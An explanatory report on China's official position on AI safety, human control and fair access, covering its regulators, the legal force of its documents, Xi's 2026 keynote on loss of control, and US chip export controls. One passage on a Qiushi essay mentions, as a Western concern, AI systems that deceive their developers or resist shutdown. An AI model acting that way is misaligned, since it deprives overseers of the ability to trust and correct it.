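# China's official position on AI safety, human control and fair access to AI

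## Who speaks for China on AI, and how binding each document is

The Chinese government says that artificial intelligence (AI) must stay safe, controllable and under human control. It also says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and that a few countries or companies must not shut developing countries out. Officials have made both claims together since October 2023, when the government issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement for an international audience. The claims now appear in presidential speeches, diplomatic papers, technical guidance and rules for companies. A company that violates some of these documents risks a heavy fine or the loss of its service, while other documents carry no legal penalty.

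China has no single AI law. On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). For now, companies face general laws on cybersecurity and data, separate rules for particular technologies, and a growing number of standards. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators make a narrow rule for each new problem.

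### The bodies that set or state the position

The Communist Party sets the direction, the state carries it out, and Xi Jinping leads both. His fullest remarks on AI used to come from study sessions of the Politburo, one of the Party's top decision-making bodies, and outsiders saw only summaries, as the China analyst Rebecca Arcesati points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. That is one reason analysts pay so much attention to his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), which he gave in public at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

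The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations, which the premier signs. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) passes most laws between the yearly sessions of the full congress, and the president then signs an order to promulgate them. The Standing Committee also ratifies treaties. On 6 November 2026 it ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The new laws it adopted that day dealt with corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctica, not AI.

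AI companies deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) more than with any other regulator. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes it as one office with two names. It makes rules and fines companies under its state name, and under its Party name it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The CAC grew out of the Party's propaganda system, and its director in 2022 was also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department. The CAC polices online speech and also writes most of China's AI rules, which helps explain what those rules treat as dangerous.

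TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, does much of the technical writing. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) call it China's most influential AI standards body. Its best-known document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. Research organisations and leading companies helped draft the second version, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025).

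The NDRC co-signed the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the main rule for chatbots and similar products, and in July 2026 it published a plan for AI cooperation with other countries. The Foreign Ministry presents China's position abroad. In August 2026 its Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, gave a speech, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, that follows Xi's keynote point by point and often word for word.

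### What happens to a company that ignores each document

| Kind of document | Issued by | AI example | What a company faces if it ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 to cover AI | Any administrative penalty: fines, loss of licence, closure, detention of individuals |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Legal 500 lists none devoted to AI | Any of these except detention |
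| Department rule, often titled "measures" | CAC and ministries | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Penalties from higher laws; failing those, warnings, correction orders or suspension of the service |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration | Technical rules for labelling AI-made content, 2025 | Breach of a legal duty |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | Many of the 27 AI standards of 2025 | No penalty as such, but trouble with regulators who use it as a benchmark |
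| Guidance | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | No penalty |
| Leader's speech | Xi | Keynote of July 2026 | No penalty, though stricter rules may follow |
| Diplomatic initiative | Central government | Global AI Governance Initiative | No penalty; the text addresses governments |

The order of the top three rows comes from the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Laws outrank State Council regulations, which outrank department rules, and the State Council can change or annul a department rule it finds inappropriate. A department may not add to anyone's obligations without grounds in a law or a State Council act. The Interim Measures therefore open by citing four laws as their basis.

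A department has little power to create penalties on its own. Where no law or regulation exists on a matter, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) lets a department create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. The State Council's notice on applying that law, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), caps these fines at 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000), or 200,000 yuan where the breach has harmed people's lives and health or financial security. Fines of this size would not change a large AI company's plans, and higher ones need State Council approval.

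The heaviest penalties for breaking the Interim Measures come from higher-ranking laws. Article 21 refers violations to the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, among others. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion for breaking those three laws. Where the higher laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn, criticise or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The power to suspend seems hard to reconcile with the Penalty Law, which counts an order to suspend business as a penalty and does not let a department create one alone. It is unclear how a Chinese court would treat the clause.

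DigiChina asked in 2022 whether CAC rules count as department rules, since the CAC belongs to the Party's Central Committee and is outside the State Council. The question probably has little practical effect here, because the Legislation Law also gives rule-making power to "bodies prescribed by law", which is broad enough to include the CAC, and six ministries and agencies signed the Interim Measures with it.

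Documents lower down the table can have more practical effect than their formal status suggests. A developer who ignores a standard may be unable to launch a product, even before any question of a penalty arises. Public chatbots must go through a filing with the CAC before launch, and the model has to meet the CAC's standards to pass, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). TC260's framework is weaker. Under the Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and rules can create penalties, and the State Council's notice declares void any penalty set by a lesser document. Yet the framework has shaped later rules and standards, according to Legal 500. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes its yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping influence without rushing out new binding rules.

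Speeches work in a similar way. They don't legally bind companies, but a prudent company treats them as notice of rules to come. After Xi called in his keynote for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that she expected stricter rules on what AI companies may release.

DiDi's case shows how misleading the formal ranking can be. The CAC had reportedly asked the company to delay its New York share listing, though no published rule required it to. DiDi listed anyway. Two days later the CAC opened a security review, and eight days into the review it published a draft rule that would make such reviews compulsory before foreign listings. It fined DiDi a year later. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so outsiders can't tell how much the ignored request influenced it. DigiChina suspects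 that politics mattered more than data security.

### Two words that carry several meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. In English, safety usually concerns accidents and unintended harm, while security concerns attackers and enemies. Translators have to choose between the two, and official translators have translated the same Chinese words differently.

UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), a set of Chinese policy texts submitted to a United Nations commission, prints the Chinese and English together. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls on countries to cooperate "so as to make AI technologies more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Shanghai Declaration, another Chinese-led statement issued the July after the Initiative, used the same four Chinese nouns in the same order, but its official English was "safety, reliability, controllability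 and fairness". English readers will take "secure" to mean resistant to hackers, but the Chinese also supports reading the Initiative's sentence as a call for AI that does less harm. A few lines later, the Initiative requires AI development to ensure "social security", which here means the safety of society, not pensions. Xi's 2026 keynote has "secure and controllable" in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another, but this difference is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

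*Anquan* also includes the security of the political order. One Chinese standard, in force since November 2025, requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions every month. It lists 31 risks, and China Media Project reports that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. Safety teams in any country would recognize other risks on the list. A Chinese company that promises to work on AI *anquan* may therefore mean censorship, protection against hackers, prevention of catastrophic accidents, or all three.

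"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is just as broad a term. Arcesati gives three common senses: political control, cybersecurity, and a preference for domestic technology over foreign suppliers. Most foreign readers assume a fourth, that people can direct, correct and stop the system. The word alone rarely shows which sense is meant, so it helps to look at who is supposed to control what. A chip is controllable if no foreign government can cut off the supply. The CAC considers a chatbot controllable if it does not produce forbidden content. Two other phrases are clearer. "Under human control" (处于人类控制之下) names humans as the controllers, and "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*), when officials apply it to AI, most likely refers to systems that behave in ways people did not intend.

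### The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023

The Initiative, dated 20 October 2023, has eleven points. TC260 later wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* to implement the Initiative, according to the framework's opening lines. Xi and Sun have both since put the Initiative first in their lists of China's contributions.

The Initiative covers risk testing and human control in the same point. It calls on governments to promote a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with stricter or lighter management according to level and category. It places the duty to keep control on those who research and develop AI. They should ensure that it "always remains under human control", make it more explainable and predictable, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The Initiative does not define human control or the risk levels, and it does not specify who runs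 the tests or what should happen to a system that fails.

The passage on equal rights is longer and more forceful. It says all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. China calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing technology as open source. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but the description fits American limits on chip sales to China. In a separate point on sovereignty, China calls on AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and condemns the use of AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. This point gives governments a claim against foreign companies and states, but gives citizens none against their own government. Other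 points do ask for privacy and freedom from discrimination.

China wants developing countries to have more say in AI governance. It also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on an international body to govern AI, which is cautious wording that commits it to very little. The body China later founded, WAICO, has its own treaty and is based in Shanghai.

### Main documents, 2023 to November 2026

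Dates for the domestic rules mostly follow Legal 500, and those for the diplomatic texts follow UNCTAD and China Media Project.

- 10 July 2023: Interim Measures on generative AI, a department rule, in force from 15 August.
- 20 October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic initiative.
- 4 July 2024: Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, a diplomatic statement.
- September 2024: AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, guidance.
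- 27 September 2024: AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, a diplomatic initiative.
- 26 July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan, a diplomatic initiative.
- 1 September 2025: start of the rules on labelling AI-made content, a department rule with a mandatory standard.
- 15 September 2025: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance; version 3.0 followed in 2026.
- October 2025: amendment of the Cybersecurity Law, with a new article on AI.
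- March 2026: start of the trial measures on ethics review of AI, a department rule.
- July 2026: start of the interim measures on human-like AI companions, a department rule.
- 17 July 2026: Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference, a leader's speech.
- July 2026: CAC initiative on governing AI agents and NDRC plan for AI cooperation, both diplomatic.
- 6 November 2026: ratification of the WAICO agreement, a treaty.

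## The official case for keeping AI under human control

Xi made the government's fullest public case for human control in his July 2026 keynote. Early in the speech, he asked how people should get along with thinking machines and how to keep AI secure once algorithms take part in decisions. He then offered four "observations". The second, a single paragraph, deals with risk.

In that paragraph Xi first says that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He then asks governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. Inherent risks arise from the model, its data or the system that supports it, as when a chatbot gives a made-up drug dose because of flaws in its training. Secondary risks are knock-on effects on society, such as job losses, and they can occur even when a model works exactly as its developer intended. TC260's safety framework divides the risks more finely.

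Xi calls for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He doesn't explain these terms, but in their ordinary sense, laws set out in advance what developers may do, monitoring detects problems in systems already being built or used, early warning alerts those who can act, and emergency response limits the damage. Xi wants these measures to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and to keep AI "always under human control". These are separate aims, because abuse is something people do with AI, while a system could escape human control without anyone intending harm. Xi ends the paragraph by objecting to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, which is part of China's case on access to AI.

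Xi returned to the subject of control in his closing remarks, saying that AI is advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must therefore make their oversight "precise and effective" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Governments would have to act before control is lost and keep updating their measures, because none will be good enough for long. "Precise" probably means that regulators should target particular dangers and leave the rest of the industry alone, though Xi did not elaborate.

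### Managing risk while development continues

Xi did not lay out his reasoning as a formal argument, but his speeches and those of his officials contain most of the steps.

The official case starts from the claim that AI is too valuable to put off. Xi called it "a new engine of world economic growth" and a "rare, historic opportunity". He put the core industries of China's "smart economy" at no less than 1 trillion yuan (about US$140 billion). Sun, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, said in August that China wants a fully smart economy and society by 2035. On this view, any delay means less growth and leaves people without services they could have had.

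Accidents and attacks also do harm, including to development itself. Sun compared development and security to the two wings of a bird and said, "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development." He mentioned reports that some AI models can attack critical infrastructure. If such an attack shut down a power grid, it would also stop the factories that AI was supposed to make more productive. Growth therefore depends partly on safety measures, and a government that neglects them to develop faster may end up both less safe and slower to develop.

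Sun also said that the two wings reinforce each other, which implies that security needs development as well. Officials explain this second point much less, but two statements from April 2025 suggest a reason. Xi told the Politburo that China needed its own "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Chen wrote that advanced nations were maliciously trying to stop latecomers from catching up, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI. On this reasoning, a country that falls behind in AI will depend on suppliers who may cut it off.

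That may well be true, but it concerns the security of the state and does not show that faster development makes AI systems safer. The two halves of the argument seem to use *anquan* in different senses, since development needs AI that does not cause disasters, while national security needs AI that China can supply for itself. A defender of the official view could reply that engineers learn to control a technology partly by building it. This would be a better argument for the second half, but neither Xi nor Sun made it in these speeches.

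The last step in the argument is that regulators should watch AI as it develops and keep adjusting the rules, because the technology changes quickly and nobody can list its dangers in advance. Xi compares the result to a "fine steed" that "gallops with both speed and stability".

People who want a pause in AI development accept much of this, including the value of the technology, but they doubt that a warning would come in time. They fear that developers will build a system that nobody can correct, before anyone knows how to make such systems safe. A warning would then be too late, so they want developers to stop until better methods exist. The official Chinese case rests on the assumption that signs of trouble will appear early enough for people to act on them. If so, China can keep most of the benefits of AI with a modest amount of safety work. If the assumption fails for even one sufficiently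 powerful system, monitoring and emergency response will fail in the case that matters most. Xi and Sun gave no reasons for the assumption, which is the weakest point of an otherwise sensible argument.

### How the leaders' wording changed

The Politburo has held only two study sessions devoted to AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. AI Safety in China describes the safety language of the 2018 session as vague. It says much the same of the Third Plenum, a 2024 meeting of the Party's Central Committee that promised "oversight systems to ensure AI safety" without specifying them.

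Xi was more concrete in April 2025. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, and said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". AI Safety in China found no earlier case of the Chinese government using that phrase about AI. The newsletter ChinaTalk noticed that the wording resembled papers that China's new counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes had handed out at a summit in Paris, so safety specialists may have had some influence on the text. Xi repeated these measures at the World AI Conference in 2026.

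Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured to the Politburo that day, works on computer vision and had rarely spoken in public about large language models. Xinhua did not report what he said. Three months after the lecture, at the 2025 World AI Conference, he warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

Xi's first known mention of loss of control was on 30 January 2026, at a Politburo session on "future industries", but it was not made public at the time. The official summary, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), contained only an instruction to "guard against related risks". *Qiushi* printed a full text around the start of June, under a title that translates as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*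 (2026). In this version, Xi asks for monitoring, warning and emergency response to deal early with new kinds of risk, listing "technology out of control" (技术失控) first, followed by ethical lapses and the misuse of data.

He was talking about several industries, not AI in particular: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines). An engineered microbe that escaped from a factory, for example, would also count as a technology out of control.

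The gap between the two versions of this speech suggests that official summaries can omit a lot. For four months, the public record suggested that Xi had said almost nothing about risk. The 2018 and 2025 summaries may have left out just as much, so the absence of loss of control from them is weak evidence that he never raised it. Editors may also have revised the January speech before *Qiushi* printed it. Arcesati is suitably careful in calling the July 2026 keynote Xi's "first known mention" of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

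The January speech also shows that Xi accepts managing the pace at which a technology develops. He told officials to "grasp the right pace of development", to go from easier projects to harder ones, and to stop local governments from following trends and "burning money". His concerns were waste and technical readiness. In his published remarks, he has not called for slowing AI on safety grounds.

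On 8 July 2026 Xi told a gathering of China's leading scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident. The consultancy Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), took this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". One phrase is weak evidence for that reading, especially since "double-edged sword" also implies benefits. The keynote nine days later is better evidence because Xi spoke publicly there about losing control of AI itself.

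He also gave the subject a more prominent place. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that safety used to come last in leaders' remarks on AI or get only a perfunctory mention. The texts mostly support her account. Risk was the fourth of five themes in the April 2025 summary and part of the last of five points in January 2026, but the second of four in the keynote. However, AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

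### The *Qiushi* essay on human judgement

Two days before the keynote, *Qiushi* published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans", 2026). It describes a different way for people to lose control.

Wen worries that people will defer to algorithms instead of using their own judgement, and that human work will shrink to labelling data for machines. Wen rejects the belief that algorithms should govern business, society and even the design of institutions, and traces it to "Western instrumental rationalism", the habit of measuring everything by efficiency. Against this belief, the essay cites Marx, who saw machines as extensions of human powers that should not come to dominate the people who made them. It also draws on the classical Chinese distinction between the Way (道) and the implement (器), in which a tool is useful while a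 larger purpose directs it, but the purpose is lost if the tool replaces it.

Wen sees the greatest danger in AI deciding who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people cannot understand or challenge its decisions. In Wen's view, people then stop being masters of the technology and become "data nodes".

None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants exactly as intended, and after some years no one there remembers how to judge an applicant without it. The engineers could switch the model off at any time, but the bank would struggle to function without it. Many Western writers on AI safety worry about systems that deceive their developers or resist shutdown. Wen doesn't discuss such systems, and making AI perfectly obedient wouldn't resolve most of the worries Wen raises in the essay.

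Wen proposes more conventional remedies: faster lawmaking, ethics reviews from research through to use, systems whose decisions people can trace and explain, and better public education about AI. Wen also wants companies to answer for the harm they cause. The essay gives duties to companies, platforms and developers, but Wen does not address algorithms that the government itself runs, although citizens may find those even harder to question. Wen insists that criticizing algorithm worship does not mean opposing technology, and that rules must keep up more promptly as the technology becomes stronger. Xi's closing remarks in the keynote follow the same pattern.

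The essay should not be read as a statement of policy. *Qiushi* is authoritative, but this was a pseudonymous commentary in an issue that mainly celebrated the Party's 105th anniversary, as shown by the contents list translated by the newsletter Sinocism (2026). Similar ideas appeared that month in a People's Daily (2026) interview with the academic Zhu Konglin, who discussed Xi's question about thinking machines and drew a red line: AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Zhu said that AI is neither good nor evil in itself and that risk comes from the way people and AI interact. This view is closer to Wen's essay than to Xi's keynote, which treats some risks as inherent in the technology.

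### Two replies to calls for slower development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow how fast they make their models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Amodei also warned of "grave danger" to America and other countries if China took the lead in AI, and argued for continued American limits on chip sales to China, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

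Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the calls for a slowdown at his regular briefing on Monday, saying that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI development and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. On Tuesday a reporter asked him about the calls again, and about how China assesses the risks of AI. Guo said that because AI is developing at "incredible speed", it is all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He repeated Xi's phrase about inherent and secondary risks and pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

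Guo's two replies are consistent if "fear-mongering" meant warnings about China. If it meant warnings that AI could be dangerous, he contradicted himself within a day and also condemned much of what Xi had said in July.

The reports of Monday's briefing support both readings. In Chinese, Guo spoke of spreading "all kinds of threat narratives" (各种威胁叙事), which could cover either sort of warning. Xinhua's Chinese report has "AI threat narratives" in its headline, presents the question as being about Altman's and Musk's calls to slow down, and does not mention Amodei. An English version about an hour later, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), added Amodei but still presented Guo's words as a response to the slowdown calls. A third version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), published late that evening, was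 the first to mention that Amodei had also described a Chinese advantage in AI as a risk to American national security. Some foreign media had already taken Guo's reply as a response to Amodei's remarks on China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) ran about four and a half hours before the third version.

The reading that concerns China is more likely. Guo put fear-mongering next to confrontation and vicious competition, both terms for rivalry between countries, and the ministry had little reason to attack a concern that its own AI coordinator had voiced three weeks earlier. The reporter on Tuesday also asked directly about risk, which invited a fuller answer. Still, Monday's wording was broad enough to cover people who sincerely warn about AI and have no quarrel with China, and Guo did not withdraw or narrow it on Tuesday.

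Reporters asked Guo about the slowdown on two consecutive days, and in Xinhua's accounts he did not say whether China supported or opposed it. He treated the speed of AI as a reason to strengthen safeguards, as Xi had done in July. Amodei, by contrast, had concluded that the companies themselves should slow down.

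## The official case for fair access and against monopoly

The other half of China's position concerns who gets access to AI, and its main target is the American limits on chip sales that Amodei defended. Chinese officials argue for fair access on behalf of developing countries, and they count China among them.

The fullest version is in Xi's July 2026 keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, and Sun added to it in August. Put together, their remarks make roughly this argument:

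1. AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity.
2. A few countries and companies hold most of the chips, leading models and data.
3. If they keep everyone else out, AI will repeat the injustices of earlier technological revolutions.
4. Developing countries are therefore owed access to AI, help in building their own capacity, and a say in the rules.

### How well the argument holds together

In his fourth observation, on global governance, Xi called AI "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". This is a fair description of language models, which developers train on text and code written by people all over the world, mostly without paying them for this use. Sun moved the remark to the passage on openness and drew a stronger conclusion from it, that openness is AI's "inherent and defining feature".

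That goes too far, because the author of a textbook also draws on centuries of other people's work and may still charge for the book. AI companies also spend billions on chips and engineers. Shared knowledge supports a claim to some of the benefits, but that claim seems to belong to the people who wrote the text. Xi and Sun assign it to those people's governments without explaining why. The claim also applies to Chinese developers as much as to American ones.

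In June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In August, Sun warned against a "law of the jungle" that would let "a few countries or companies" monopolize AI resources. Officials use "monopoly" loosely, since a few suppliers are not strictly a monopoly. Their complaint is hard to dispute for chips, because very few companies can design or make the most advanced ones.

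The case is weaker for models, partly because of what Chinese companies have achieved. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that users across the developing world find Chinese open-source models appealing and often cheaper than American ones, which are mostly closed. A government that dislikes an American company's terms can download a Chinese model instead. China is also one of the few countries that make leading models, which makes it an unusual spokesman for countries that have none. Xi had asked governments to help "Global South countries" build capacity, and Sun's English text paraphrases this as "other Global South countries". The added word may be only a translator's choice, but it counts China among the countries with a grievance.

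Xi wants governments to avoid "new historical injustice in AI", but he did not say what the old injustice was. Since he opened the speech with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, he most likely meant industrialisation, when the countries that first had the new machines came to dominate many that did not. The comparison has some force because a country that gets strong AI early can use it to do better research, earn more, and pay for the next generation of AI.

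Still, colonised countries suffered conquest, which is different from getting a technology late. A country has a real complaint if others deliberately keep it out of AI. But if it lacks AI because it lacks electricity, it has a complaint only if richer countries owe it help. Many people believe they do, but Xi's historical argument doesn't show this.

The case for fair access is strongest when it addresses dependence. Suppose a health ministry in a poor country builds its clinics' record-keeping and triage around a foreign company's model. The company could raise the price or withdraw the service, or its home government could order it to. The ministry had no part in writing the rules that allow this and has nobody who could build a replacement. Access alone doesn't solve the problem, because the supplier can take it away. The ministry also needs its own skilled staff and computing power,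 and its government needs a voice where countries negotiate the rules. This argument holds whether or not AI contains humanity's collective wisdom.

Xi's third observation adds a cultural reason, that AI should not undermine "the diversity of world civilizations". Sun was more direct and objected to AI that carries the outlook of a single region or "the culture of one country only". There is also a practical problem behind this language. Models learn from digital text, and many languages have little of it. A model that works well in English may work badly for a farmer who speaks one of those languages, so here too, buying access to somebody else's model is often not enough. Sun mentioned this shortage of text and said that China supports other countries in developing models based on their own languages.

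### The American controls on chips

Xi ended his paragraph on risk by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He did not name the United States, but Ng and Chan call this a longstanding Chinese complaint and connect it to American-led restrictions on technology.

The American government has widened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, released the latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. (American official documents now write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence,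 because of an executive order.) At the end of November 2026 the controls were as follows.

| Buyer or use | American rule for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, and companies anywhere with a Chinese headquarters or parent | Licence needed; the most advanced chips banned for China, some lesser ones judged case by case |
| Data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to such companies | Licence needed under the November rule, judged case by case |
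| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence needed under the November rule, except for companies with an American headquarters or parent |
| Buyers in some other countries on American control lists | Licence needed |
| Buyers elsewhere | No general licence requirement |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for lesser chips.

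The main new measure in November was the control on remote access. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) connects the rule to the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

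The new control applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Leading developers have trained on clusters more than a hundred times that size, so the limit would stop a Chinese company from training a leading model in this way but would still allow smaller jobs. Data centres that already supply more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

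Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying a state's own law to dealings between foreigners abroad, such as a Malaysian company renting computers to a Chinese one. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persists, as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

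#### Washington's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a serious reason for the rule, which is that anyone with enough advanced chips can train models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, run cyber-espionage or disrupt an enemy's computer networks. A model that is good at writing software is also likely to be good at finding weaknesses in it, so a chip seller can't separate harmless buyers from dangerous ones by asking what they plan to build. The seller also can't take the model back once it exists. But chips are physical objects that officials can count and license. A Chinese company can train the same model on chips it rents in Malaysia as on chips it owns in Shanghai, so controlling shipments alone would leave a large loophole.

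Sun accepted part of this when he mentioned reports that some models can attack critical infrastructure. If those reports are right, advanced chips are a security matter, and the two governments disagree about how far the controls should go.

The Chinese complaint has some substance on that question. The rule covers every company headquartered in China, whether or not it has military links, and the bureau wrote that it wants to undermine those companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The bureau isn't trying to stop all Chinese AI business, since it exempted the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. But some conditions in the January rule are also hard to explain by concern about weapons alone. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and production for China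 must not take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

Many people in Washington believe that staying ahead in AI is itself a matter of national security, and they may be right. But on that view national security covers almost the whole AI industry, which is what Chinese officials mean by overstretching.

China's position has a similar gap. Its complaint that Washington overstretches national security implies that some restrictions are legitimate, but neither Xi nor Guo has said which. China has also not always followed its own principle. In October 2025 it announced rare earth export controls that covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, though it suspended them the next month. AsiaOne's *China's Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit* (2026) notes that Washington, Brussels and others worry about the leverage China gains from its dominance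 of supply chains.

#### What the controls mean for developing countries

Most developing countries are not on the November list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration never enforced it and has now formally removed it. For a typical poor country, a lack of money and electricity is probably a bigger obstacle to AI than American licensing.

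The five countries on the new list have a better case. A Malaysian company that wants advanced chips now needs an American licence, while an American company building in Malaysia doesn't need one if the exporter files reports. Washington's reason is the risk that buyers will pass chips on to China, and it presumably finds American companies easier to police. The Malaysian company is still worse off in its own country because of who owns it. This supports China's fairness argument better than anything Xi or Sun mentioned. But in Xinhua's account, Guo spoke of harm to Chinese companies, China's trade with other countries and global supply chains, and did not argue on behalf of Malaysian or Brazilian companies.

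Xi had a good opportunity to do so that week, when he hosted the yearly meetings of APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies that includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. In a speech to business leaders on 18 November, *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026), he praised the region's many large AI models as a source of growth and called for closer cooperation on AI and for "free and open trade and investment". The next day, as the American rule took effect, he told the region's leaders in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026) that innovation needs an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment for cooperation". He also called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and wanted AI applied widely.

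At APEC, Xi discussed AI in terms of trade and growth and did not repeat July's language about historical injustice. He was probably adapting to his audience, since APEC includes the United States, Japan and other rich economies, and he was about to meet President Trump. In his remarks on innovation, the closest he came to mentioning the chip controls was the word "nondiscriminatory."

### The UN resolution and the two action plans

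To show that other countries agree with them, Chinese officials usually begin with a resolution that China introduced, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. It aims to narrow the gaps in AI between and within countries, above all by building developing countries' abilities through shared knowledge, funding and practical help, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). The South Centre (2024), a policy institute that developing countries set up, described the resolution's purpose similarly, so China is not alone in its interest in capacity building.

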